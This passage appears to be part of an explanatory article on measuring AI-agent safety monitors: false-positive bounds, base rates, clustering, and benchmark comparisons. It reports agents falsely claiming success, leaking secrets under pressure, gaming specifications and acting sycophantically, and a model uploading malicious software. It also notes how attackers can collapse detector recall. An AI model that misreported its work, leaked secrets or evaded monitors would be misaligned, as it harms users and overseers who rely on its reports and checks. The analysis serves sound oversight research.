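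The same method gives a much lower floor on precision for a monitor that rarely flags. In 1,000 transcripts, Monitor B's FPR bound allows about three false alarms. If its recall is really 10%, it also makes two correct flags, so its precision is 40%. If its recall is only 1.2%, the lower end of its interval, it averages about a quarter of a correct flag, and its precision is about 8%. The classifier has a high floor because it finds most of the attacks, so its correct flags outnumber any false alarms that the test could have missed. Monitor B has a lower FPR bound than the classifier, but it finds too few attacks for its correct flags to outnumber its possible false alarms.

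A bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. Of the 825 records, 225 were "hard negatives", harmless records that are difficult to tell from attacks. Zero flags on these 225 gives an upper bound of 1.3%, almost four times the bound for the whole set. The 1.3% bound is more relevant for an operator whose traffic consists mostly of such cases.

This classifier flagged nothing on the AgentDojo benchmark. With no false positives in 392 benign runs, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.76% on the FPR, which is as good as any other bound in this section. But the classifier also flagged 0 of 2,294 hijacked runs, and the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.13% on its recall.

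### Cases that resemble each other

Those AgentDojo figures count every run as independent evidence, which overstates how much evidence there is. The 2,686 runs come from only 117 tasks, because several models attempted the same tasks and many runs repeated a task with a different attack. If a task's wording sets off a false alarm in one run, it may well do so in the others. Abbasi and colleagues allow for this in their AgentDojo intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. Smith and colleagues also assumed independence, but that is more reasonable for newborn babies, since a doctor can learn little about one healthy baby's result from another's.

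Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always alike). Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the 980 benign transcripts were ten attempts at each of 98 tasks, and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5 and the effective sample size about 178. With zero false positives, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would rise from 0.31% to 1.7%. If all ten attempts at a task always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 98 and the bound would be 3.0%.

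An evaluator who sees zero false positives can't estimate ρ from the results, because there are no flags that could cluster. The cautious choice is to count tasks.

### Calls and episodes

An evaluator of AI agents also has to decide what to count as one case. It could be a single tool call, a transcript or an entire episode in which an agent works through a task. This choice can change whether a monitor's false-positive rate looks low or high.

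*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) gives results for both calls and episodes. In each episode, a "target" agent holds a secret, such as an access token, which its operator has told it never to share. A "peer" agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The target often refuses several times before giving in. Each time the target's model is about to write a reply or use a tool, a probe reads the model's activations and estimates whether this call will leak the secret.

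Raghav set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 5% of calls in separate control episodes, where the peer never asked for the secret. The probe then read new episodes with the model Qwen3-32B as the target. In 38 of them the target leaked the secret, and in 51 it refused throughout. The table shows the results at this threshold and at a much stricter one:

| | Threshold set on control calls | Stricter threshold |
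|---|---|---|
| Leaking calls caught | 31 of 38 (82%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Leaking episodes caught | 33 of 38 (87%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Calls flagged in refusing episodes | 77 of 1,407 (5.5%) | 2 of 1,407 (0.1%) |
| Refusing episodes with at least one flag | 30 of 51 (59%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |

If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the 5.5% describes the reviewer's workload. The 59% matters more if a flag stops the agent, because the probe would interrupt most of the episodes in which the agent kept the secret. It would also interrupt ordinary work. In the 19 new control episodes, the probe flagged only 3.7% of calls, but it flagged at least one call in 12 of the episodes.

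A small rate per call adds up over a long episode. The refusing episodes had a median of 23 scored calls. If the probe flagged 5% of calls independently, an episode of that length would have a 69% chance (1 − 0.95²³) of containing at least one flag. The observed figure was lower, at 59% (30 of 51). Raghav attributes this to clustering, since several flags in one episode interrupt it only once. The gap alone is weak evidence for clustering, because the exact interval for the observed figure is about 44% to 72%, which includes 69%. But clustering is likely anyway, because each call's input contains the whole conversation so far, so neighbouring calls share most of their text.

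Because the flags cluster, they interrupt fewer episodes than the same number of scattered flags would, but the 5.5% is also less certain than it would be if the 1,407 calls were independent. The 51 episodes may not be fully independent either, since all the test episodes came from five scenarios built on one template.

Whether a flag is a false positive can depend on whether results are counted by call or by episode. At the threshold set on control calls, the probe raised 129 flags in the episodes where the peer asked for the secret. Of these, 31 were on leaking calls, 77 were in refusing episodes, and 21 were on earlier calls in episodes that later ended in a leak. Those 21 flags are false positives when counted by call, which puts the probe's precision at 24%, but they are early warnings when counted by episode. Two of the 33 leaking episodes that the probe caught had only these early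 flags.

The paper's catch rate of 21%, with only 0.1% of calls flagged, comes from the stricter threshold. Raghav chose that threshold so that about 5% of refusing episodes would contain a flag. The 82% catch rate comes from a different threshold, so it can't be combined with the 0.1% flag rate. Raghav also chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes themselves, to illustrate the trade-off. A threshold chosen for the same 5% target on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of the refusing test episodes.

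At the stricter threshold, the probe begins to resemble Monitor B. Eight of its 13 flags were on leaking calls, a precision of 62%, compared with 24% before. But with only 13 flags, the exact confidence interval for that precision runs from 32% to 86%.

The study also tested a probe on a second model, gpt-oss-20b. With its threshold set on control calls from earlier episodes, the probe caught eight of 26 leaking calls and flagged none of the 490 calls in 27 refusing episodes. The upper bound on its FPR is 0.6% counted by call, but 10.5% counted by episode (0 of 27). The bound for calls is valid only if the calls are independent, while the bound for episodes requires only that the episodes are independent, even if the calls within each one are similar. An operator who plans to halt an agent at the first flag should therefore allow for the probe wrongly halting as many as one refusing episode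 in ten.

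## What changes when the bad behaviour is rare?

The invented test set has 20 bad transcripts in 1,000. In ordinary use, a monitor may read thousands of transcripts for every bad one. Even if its recall and FPR stay the same, its precision falls, because per 1,000 transcripts it catches fewer bad ones and wrongly flags about as many harmless ones.

The identity for the flag rate shows how far precision falls. Dividing its first term, the correct flags, by the whole flag rate gives precision:

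precision = base rate × recall / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns recall (the chance that the monitor flags a bad case) into precision (the chance that a flagged case is bad).

For Monitor C at a base rate of 2%, the formula gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.010), or 61.5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0102), or about 7%. At the lower rate, 100 out of 100,000 transcripts would be bad, and C would flag 80 of those along with about 1,019 harmless ones. Reviewers would find that about one flag in 14 was right, down from three in five, although the monitor hadn't changed.

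Monitor B raised no false alarms in the test, so the formula gives it a precision of 100% at any base rate. But 980 benign transcripts only show that its FPR is probably below 0.31%. The last column uses that upper bound:

| Base rate | Monitor C | Monitor B, FPR of 0% | Monitor B, FPR of 0.31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.7% | 100% | 97% |
| 2% | 61.5% | 100% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 7.3% | 100% | 3% |

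Whether B's FPR is zero or 0.31% hardly matters when the base rate is 50%. But at a base rate of 0.1%, all of B's flags are right if its FPR is zero, and only about one in 30 is right if its FPR is 0.31%.

A larger test would narrow the range, and the required size follows from the same formula. For at least half of the flags to be right at a base rate of 0.1%, recall must be at least 999 times the FPR. A monitor with 80% recall therefore needs an FPR of 0.08% or less. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 3,700 benign cases with no false alarms to show that the FPR is this low. The invented test set has only 980, so even a monitor that made no mistakes on it could be wrong in most of its flags at that base rate.

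### Axelsson's argument

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge what a positive result means, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this point to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, starting with a medical example. If a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

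He then imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, make 20 bad records in a million, a base rate of 0.002%. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. He calculated what different detectors would achieve there:

| FPR | Recall | False alarms per day | Precision |
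|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 2% |

At this site, an FPR of 1 in 1,000 means 50 false alarms for every intrusion, even though it is ten times lower than Monitor C's. Axelsson concluded that the FPR is the limiting factor in intrusion detection, and that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to find, not with the number of harmless events.

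People's tolerance for false alarms is harder to calculate. Nobody had tested it experimentally in intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded from them that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. Most of the detectors he reviewed failed to meet that standard, and several had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high.

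*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) estimates how many analysts a site would need to check its false alarms. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day takes in about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them and an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, the site needs almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. The example is extreme, since analysts would group alerts before reading them, and Erbacher concedes that detectors working on whole sessions have less of a problem. At the same rate of 12 alerts an hour, Monitor C's 1,099 flags per 100,000 transcripts would take one analyst about 92 hours to check.

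Axelsson's argument is weak when recall is low. He wrote that even quite a large difference in recall doesn't change precision much, and this holds for his figures at 70% and 100% recall. But with a recall of 10%, like Monitor B's, the same FPR of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 17%. Precision depends on the ratio of recall to FPR, so a tenfold drop in recall lowers precision as much as a tenfold rise in FPR. The FPR is the limiting factor only for a detector that already finds most intrusions, because its recall can't rise much further, while its FPR may still be able to fall by a factor of a hundred.

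### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

Researchers who test monitors for AI agents seldom measure them at low base rates. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, between 16% and 86% were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues found the evaluations through targeted searches, not a systematic review, so they may have missed better ones.

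They then worked out what their own detectors would do at lower attack rates. One was the detector that counts tool calls, which had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift. The AUROC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked record higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At its chosen threshold, the detector caught 77.1% of the attacked records and flagged 19.2% of the harmless ones.

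About half of the records in that test set were attacked, which makes the detector's precision about 80%. At an attack rate of 2%, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for every correct one. At 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%. The AUROC stays at 0.879 in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the attack rate.

Precision also depends on which harmless records the monitor receives. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign records but 38.7% of the hard negatives, the harmless records that resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless traffic were ordinary and 3.9% if it were all hard negatives. Cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% while the harmless traffic stayed ordinary would lower precision by about as much. An operator who knows the exact attack rate but not the mix of harmless traffic can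 therefore misjudge precision by a factor of three.

A monitor that ranks cases better can have the same problem. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. Running on the open model Llama 3.3, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo and caught 90% of the hijacked runs, but it also flagged 17.3% of the benign ones. If 2% of runs were attacks, fewer than 10% of its alerts would be correct. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged far fewer benign runs on AgentDojo, and 32% of its alerts would be correct at the same attack rate. But on AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of the harmless records, and only 5.4% of its alerts would be correct.

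### How a strict target leads to silence

Axelsson's target was a recall of 70% and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, so a detector that never raises an alarm would not meet it. But a developer who can't build a better detector can lower the FPR only by raising the threshold, which also lowers recall.

The earlier bell-curve example, with harmless scores centred on 0 and bad ones on 2, shows how high that cost can be. Suppose the developer raises the threshold until half of the flags are right:

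| Base rate | Threshold required | Recall that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4.2 | 1.4% |
| 0.002% | 6.2 | 0.001% |

At Axelsson's base rate, this detector would meet the precision target but catch about one intrusion in 85,000. His site has two intrusions a day, so the detector would catch roughly one every 117 years.

The loss is hard to see from the other figures, since the FPR and precision both improve. Axelsson points out that the share of unflagged cases that are harmless stays close to 100% whatever the recall, because nearly all cases are harmless. At a base rate of 0.1%, that share is 99.98% for Monitor C and 99.9% for Monitor A, which detects nothing.

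Abbasi and colleagues saw recall fall in this way when they moved a detector to new data. The detector, a small neural network that reads the sequence of an agent's tool calls, caught 68% of attacks on the standard test. It raised far too many alerts in areas of work with unfamiliar tools, so they used 200 unlabelled records from each new area to reset its threshold and bring the number of alerts back to its earlier level. This lowered recall to between 12% and 27% in an after-the-fact analysis at a 2% attack rate.

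Choosing a detector by its precision can also go wrong. In the study's main comparison on AgentDrift, the text classifier was the only detector with more than half of its alerts correct at a 2% attack rate, yet it flagged nothing on AgentDojo.

An operator can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold so high. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, notes that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies for deciding how to respond. A simple rule in the same spirit is to act against an agent only when Monitor C has flagged two of its transcripts. If one agent in 1,000 is bad, misbehaves in both transcripts, and C's errors on the two are independent, precision rises from 7% to 86%, while recall falls only from 80% to 64%. Errors on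 the same agent are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

### What zero alerts mean in live use

Suppose that a monitor has read N live sessions and reviewers have found no real incident among its flags. How common could incidents still be? If a share q of sessions contain an incident and the monitor's recall is r, each session has a probability of q × r of producing a correct flag. No correct flags in N sessions is a zero count like those in the previous section, so the rule of three puts q × r below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Dividing by r gives:

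q ≤ 3 / (N × r)

For 10,000 sessions, the limits are:

| Monitor | Recall | Upper bound on the incident rate | Incidents in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | none | any number |
| B | 10% | 0.3% | 30 |
| C | 80% | 0.04% | about 4 |

Reading more sessions lowers the rate in the third column but not the number of incidents in the last column. After a million sessions without a correct flag, B's bound on the rate is 0.003%, which still allows up to 30 incidents.

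These limits are correct only if the recall figures are. The test had only 20 positive cases, so B's recall could be as low as 1.2%, which would raise its limit from 30 incidents to about 250.

The formula also assumes that the monitor read all N sessions, but developers' coverage has had gaps. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents, so the monitoring had previously covered less. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a much larger gap. The filters couldn't raise alerts on those chats, so the chats don't belong in N.

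Recall in live use must also match recall in the test, which is doubtful when the live incidents are of a new kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible, but had the impression that similar behaviours might exist undetected. An evaluator can't measure recall on a behaviour without examples of it.

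Detection also depends on reviewers recognising correct flags. If they wrongly dismiss a quarter of them, C's effective recall falls from 80% to 60%, and the limit rises from about four incidents to five.

At its FPR of 1.02%, Monitor C should raise about 102 false alarms in 10,000 harmless sessions, so if it raised no flags at all, it would almost certainly have stopped working. A lack of flags from Monitor B wouldn't reveal a failure in the same way, because its test results lead us to expect none when nothing bad happens.

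To apply the formula to a real company, an outsider needs the number of sessions, flags and confirmed incidents. Anthropic came close to providing these in September 2026, though for a search of old transcripts rather than for live monitoring. It was looking for cases where its models had reached the open internet during tests of their hacking skills. The search covered 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents that were already known and nothing else as severe.

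That is one incident per 120 million transcripts, though some incidents involved more than one transcript. At that rate, a single monitor would need an FPR below 1 in 120 million for half of its flags to be correct. Demonstrating this would take about 360 million benign cases without a false alarm. Anthropic's initial scan was far less precise, with more than two million flags per incident, but it cut the transcripts Claude had to read to 2% of the total.

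The result is some evidence that there were no other incidents of this kind. But finding all four known incidents is consistent with a recall as low as about 40%, the lower end of the exact two-sided 95% interval. Anthropic already knew about all four, so they may also have influenced what the scan looked for. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had reported three of them in July, after a review of transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, so the July review either didn't cover that transcript or missed the incident.

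All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. The 3/(N × r) formula assumes incidents occur independently, and these clearly did not. Hundreds of millions of transcripts from properly isolated tests would provide very little evidence about the few environments with the fault.

### When a quiet monitor is worth having

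A monitor with low recall can still be the right choice when few people are available to check its flags. Suppose there are 100,000 transcripts with a base rate of 0.1%, and reviewers can check 100 flags. If monitor B's FPR really is close to zero, it raises about ten flags, all correct, and the reviewers find ten incidents in under an hour. Monitor C raises 1,099 flags. If the reviewers check 100 of them at random, they find about seven incidents and spend more than eight hours.

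That advantage depends on an FPR that the test couldn't confirm. At the upper bound of 0.31%, B would raise about 315 flags, and 100 of them would contain about three incidents. The advantage also disappears if C gives each transcript a score, because the reviewers could then start with the most suspicious transcripts. If B is C with a higher threshold, B's flags are at the top of C's list, and the reviewers would find B's ten incidents before moving on to others. It is usually better to keep the scores and choose where to stop based on the size of the review team than to build a high threshold into the monitor.

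A monitor that rarely flags anything can still be useful as an extra layer. A short list of rules that catches 10% of incidents, with hardly any false alarms, takes very little compute to run beside Monitor C. If the two miss cases independently, adding the rules raises recall from 80% to 82%. But if C reads only what the rules flag, the pair can't catch more than 10%. A lightweight layer at the front of a pipeline should therefore flag too much, as Anthropic's scan for web addresses did.

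The best argument for accepting low recall is that misconduct may be repeated. A monitor with 10% recall has a 90% chance of missing any one incident, but its chance of missing all of 22 independent incidents is 0.9²², or just under 10%. If one detection leads to an investigation that uncovers the rest, Monitor B may be good enough. On average, however, B first detects misconduct at the tenth incident, while C does so at the first or second.

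The 90% also assumes that every incident has the same 10% chance of detection. An AI system that misbehaves repeatedly may well do it the same way each time, and some methods are easier to detect than others. Suppose that all 22 incidents use one method. An average recall of 10% could then mean several things:

| Recall by method | Chance of catching at least one of 22 |
|---|---|
| 10% for every method | 90% |
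| 20% for half of the methods, 0% for the rest | 50% |
| 100% for one method in ten, 0% for the rest | 10% |

The last row describes a list of rules that detects one trick perfectly and no others. If the system uses a different trick, the rules will miss it however often the system repeats it.

Real monitors can miss many cases for one shared reason. When Abbasi and colleagues changed a single property of the attacked records, one that attackers can control, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the detector that counts tool calls and from 68% to zero for the neural network. The detectors' misses were plainly not independent. Neither detector's FPR changed, because the harmless records stayed the same. The researchers didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have worked on an agent.

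Repetition doesn't help catch a single severe incident either. B has one chance in ten of catching it, and C has four in five. Whether C is worth the extra reviewing depends on how rare and how harmful such incidents are. At a base rate of 0.1%, choosing C over a B with no false alarms means checking about 16 more flags for each additional incident caught, which takes 1.3 hours at 12 flags an hour. At Axelsson's base rate of 0.002%, it means checking about 730 more flags, which takes 61 hours. Few companies would spend 61 hours to learn that an agent had deleted a branch of a code repository, but many would spend that long to stop an agent from uploading malicious software to a public package index. The Next Web reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded such software in one of the four incidents.

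## What have monitoring benchmarks found?

Some monitors in published tests look a lot like Monitor B. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared several monitors that check an AI agent's actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. Yang had labelled 133 of the 300 test actions "allow", 129 "block" and 38 "warn", a label for moderately risky actions. The simplest monitor was a blocklist of 50 text patterns for well-known dangerous commands, such as one that deletes everything on a disk. It had an FPR of 0% but missed 88.4% of the actions it should have blocked.

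### A blocklist with no false alarms

The size of each group turns the published rates back into counts:

| Monitor | Dangerous actions caught (of 129) | Safe actions flagged (of 133) | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 15 (11.6%) | 0 (0%) | 11.6 points |
| NeMo Guardrails | 129 (100%) | 128 (96.2%) | 3.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 with a short prompt | 126 (97.7%) | 10 (7.5%) | 90.2 points |
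| AgentTrust, rules only | 122 (94.6%) | 3 (2.3%) | 92.3 points |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 128 (99.2%) | 12 (9.0%) | 90.2 points |

The published accuracy of 49.3% supports these counts. The blocklist judged 148 of the 300 actions correctly, which is the 133 safe actions it allowed plus the 15 dangerous ones it caught.

The blocklist has a lower FPR than AgentTrust's rules, with no false alarms in 133 safe actions compared with three. Two equally good monitors would split three false alarms this unevenly about a quarter of the time. The difference in detections, 15 for the blocklist and 122 for AgentTrust's rules, is far too large to be chance. A vendor could truthfully advertise the blocklist's perfect false-positive rate, even though Yang included the blocklist only as a lower bound and calls its miss rate catastrophic.

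NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for controlling chatbots, is close to Monitor D because it caught every dangerous action by flagging almost everything. Yang repeated the comparison on a second set of 630 actions, with similar results. The blocklist flagged none of the 188 safe actions and caught 51 of the 344 dangerous ones (14.8%), while NeMo flagged 185 of the safe actions and caught all the dangerous ones. The blocklist was more accurate on the first set (49.3% against 44.7%), but NeMo was more accurate on the second (55.1% against 37.9%). Dangerous actions made up a larger share of the second set, which favours a monitor that flags nearly everything.

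The two monitors make opposite kinds of errors partly because NeMo's check is much broader than the blocklist's. The blocklist compares each action with 50 known commands, so it misses any danger that isn't on the list or that an attacker has written in another way. NeMo uses a language model to classify each action as safe or unsafe. A broader check usually produces both more detections and more false alarms.

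Breadth can't be the whole explanation. NeMo flagged 128 safe actions using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, but the same model with a different prompt flagged only ten. Yang attributes NeMo's result to a design meant for chatbots rather than to tuning. The DeepSeek result suggests that the prompt, or the way NeMo used the model's answers, contributed heavily.

Among the better monitors, DeepSeek-V3 missed fewer dangerous actions than AgentTrust's rules, although Yang claims that the rules beat the other monitors on every measure. DeepSeek-V3 missed three on the first set and six on the second, while the rules missed seven and 22. On the second set it raised six false alarms, only two more than the rules. Its main disadvantage is speed, since it took more than a second per action and the rules took about two milliseconds.

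AgentTrust's two rates also exclude actions that Yang labelled "warn", so they don't count errors on those actions. A "warn" verdict counts as a false alarm on a safe action and as a miss on a dangerous one, so a monitor that always answered "warn" would have an FPR of 100% and a recall of 0%.

Those omitted actions matter when DeepSeek-V3 reviews everything the rules don't block. On the second set, adding this review raised the number of dangerous actions caught from 322 to 343 and false alarms from four to nine, but accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.5%, a loss of about 31 correct verdicts. Yang attributes the drop to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones, but this set has nearly twice as many dangerous actions as safe ones. The five extra false alarms explain only a small part of the loss, so most of it must come from the 98 actions labelled "warn", where the combined monitor gave many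 more wrong verdicts than the rules alone.

### Twenty-two monitors on the same cases

AutoMonitor-Bench offers broader evidence than a single blocklist on whether low false-positive rates usually come with high miss rates. Yang and colleagues ran 22 language models as monitors on the same 1,505 pairs of cases and found a correlation of −0.54 between miss rate and false-positive rate. Monitors with fewer false alarms tended to miss more, but the correlation accounts for less than a third of the variation in miss rates. Grok-4-Fast, for example, had one of the lowest false-positive rates and was still among the most balanced monitors.

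The pattern is clearer within the three kinds of misbehaviour in the benchmark. "Safety and permission violations" include harmful answers and insecure code. In "sycophancy and bias", a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. In "specification gaming", a model exploits a flaw in how someone will judge its work. The benchmark paper gives detailed results for four monitors, shown here as miss rate / FPR:

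| Monitor | Safety and permission violations (586 pairs) | Sycophancy and bias (481 pairs) | Specification gaming (438 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

In every column, the monitor with the lowest FPR also has the highest miss rate. On sycophancy, Qwen3-14B had the fewest false alarms, about 67 in 481 benign cases, but it missed about 236 of the 481 cases of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also tried two other prompts. Across all three prompts and three categories, the monitor with the lowest FPR had the highest miss rate in eight of nine comparisons.

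However, a low FPR doesn't have to mean fewer detections. On sycophancy, Gemini-2.5-Flash had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, because it was better at telling sycophantic cases from non-sycophantic ones.

One of the other prompts required the monitor to quote evidence for its verdict. Over the whole benchmark, it had these effects:

| Monitor | Miss rate, plain prompt → evidence prompt | FPR, plain prompt → evidence prompt | Change in recall minus FPR |
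|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% → 25% | 32% → 50% | −7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% → 13% | 41% → 53% | −8 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% → 7% | 36% → 58% | −14 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% → 20% | 39% → 36% | +13 points |

The first three monitors missed less because they flagged more, and their false alarms rose faster than their detections. Judged by miss rates alone, the evidence prompt would look like an improvement for all four monitors. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompts mainly change the balance between misses and false alarms instead of making a monitor more reliable. The first three results fit that conclusion, but Qwen3-14B had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

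### Training that silences a monitor

The most striking zeros in AutoMonitor-Bench come from monitors that Yang and colleagues trained themselves. They took a small open model, Qwen3-8B, trained it on one kind of misbehaviour at a time, and tested it on the other kinds too. Training on insecure code had these effects:

| Test | Recall, before → after | FPR, before → after | Recall minus FPR, before → after |
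|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 85.2% → 99.7% | 39.5% → 2.9% | 45.7 → 96.8 points |
| Specification gaming in code | 56.7% → 10.1% | 46.6% → 1.0% | 10.1 → 9.1 points |
| Sycophancy in reasoning tasks | 47.2% → 25.5% | 8.3% → 0.0% | 38.9 → 25.5 points |

The FPR fell sharply in all three tests, but only the first shows a better monitor. On specification gaming, the FPR dropped from 46.6% to 1.0%, while the gap between recall and FPR hardly changed. The model flagged far less often but was no better at recognising the misbehaviour. On sycophancy, its FPR fell to zero, but it also lost about half of its detections.

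Ranking the three tests by FPR after training would put sycophancy first and insecure code last, although the training helped only on insecure code. The zero for sycophancy isn't due to rounding, because the category has 481 benign cases in total and a single false alarm would have raised the rate to at least 0.2%.

The monitor trained on harmful answers to questions also raised no false alarms on sycophancy in question answering, but it missed 72.5% of the sycophantic cases, up from 59.6% before training.

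These monitors had probably learned to recognise the training examples and treat everything else as harmless. The same thing happened to the text classifier that learned artifacts of one collection of hijacked agents and then flagged nothing in another. Training can also make a monitor flag too much. After training on sycophancy in question answering, Qwen3-8B missed only 5.6% of insecure code but flagged 76.3% of secure code. Evaluators can detect both failures only by testing a trained monitor on kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training data, with benign cases for each kind.

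### Equal flag rates, unequal test sets

To stop a monitor from scoring well just by flagging very little, an evaluator could make every monitor flag the same share of cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares monitors this way on "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. In one example, an airline's customer-service agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, but the database contains no refund.

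Advani collected 9,876 records of simulated customer service. The agents completed the task in 8,146 of them and falsely claimed success in 616. In most of the rest, they admitted failure or handed the customer over to a human. One monitor was a text classifier trained on words and pairs of words. The other was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest language-model judge Advani tried, which read each record without the agent's closing message.

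At a flag rate of 5%, the classifier found 51% of the false successes and the judge found 6%. This comparison may not be fair. Because the flag rate was the same for both, neither monitor could gain by flagging less, but recall at a fixed flag rate also depends on the base rate, and the two monitors were tested on different mixes of cases.

The difference in base rates can be estimated from the published precision. The classifier flagged 5% of the cases it read, and 72% of those flags were correct, so correct flags made up 3.6% of all cases. If those were 51% of the false successes, false successes made up about 7% of its test set. The same calculation for the judge, with a precision of 56% and a recall of 6%, gives a base rate of around 45%. The judge's test set had 295 records, including about 105 honest failures and about 105 real successes, which leaves about 85 false successes. This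 comparison excludes the honest failures, so false successes were about 85 of the remaining 190 cases, or 45%, which fits the estimate.

When 45% of cases are positive, a monitor that flags 5% of cases can find at most 11% of the positives, even if every flag is correct. The judge found 6% of the positives out of a possible 11%, while the classifier found 51% out of a possible 71%. Advani's claim that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes "at the same flag rate" therefore exaggerates its advantage.

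The FPR gives a fairer comparison, because neither recall nor FPR depends on the base rate. It follows from the published figures and the two base rates:

| Flag rate | Classifier: recall | Classifier: precision | Classifier: FPR | Judge: recall | Judge: precision | Judge: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | about 1.5% | 6% | 56% | about 4% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | about 5% | 13% | 58% | about 8% |
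| 20% | 89% | 31% | about 15% | 25% | 55% | about 16% |

The classifier still performs much better than the judge. It found 72% of the false successes with an FPR of about 5%, while the judge found 13% with an FPR of about 8%. The classifier's AUROC was also higher, at about 0.83 against 0.64.

The judge's precision is misleading too. At flag rates of 10% and 20%, it was higher than the classifier's, but flagging at random would have given a precision of about 45% on the judge's test set and 7% on the classifier's.

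According to Advani, the judges were weak because they were more likely to believe an agent that confidently said it had finished, whatever the database showed. The classifier learned the vocabulary of particular businesses, so when Advani trained it on airline records and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67, close to the judge's. An operator in a new line of business would need to label some of its own examples before using the classifier.

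### Gains on both rates

If recall rises and the FPR falls on the same cases, the monitor has become better at distinguishing good cases from bad ones, whatever the base rate, because a change of threshold alone can't produce that result.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find decisions by a coding agent that its user ought to check. One part, FeedbackTrace, uses real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor sees the record only up to that objection. Another part, SilentSwap, uses programs whose behaviour the researchers had changed so that it no longer matched the documentation, though the existing tests still passed.

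They gave each monitor the same cases in two forms. One was the raw record or code. The other was a graph that groups related pieces of evidence, such as a user's request, the commands the agent ran in response and what it then told the user. For a separate test of false alarms, they used 50 cases with a decision worth reporting and 50 without one in each part of the benchmark. Some of the results were:

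| Monitor and part | Input | Positive cases flagged (of 50) | Benign cases flagged (of 50) | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, FeedbackTrace | raw | 23 | 18 | 10 points |
| | graph | 27 | 8 | 38 points |
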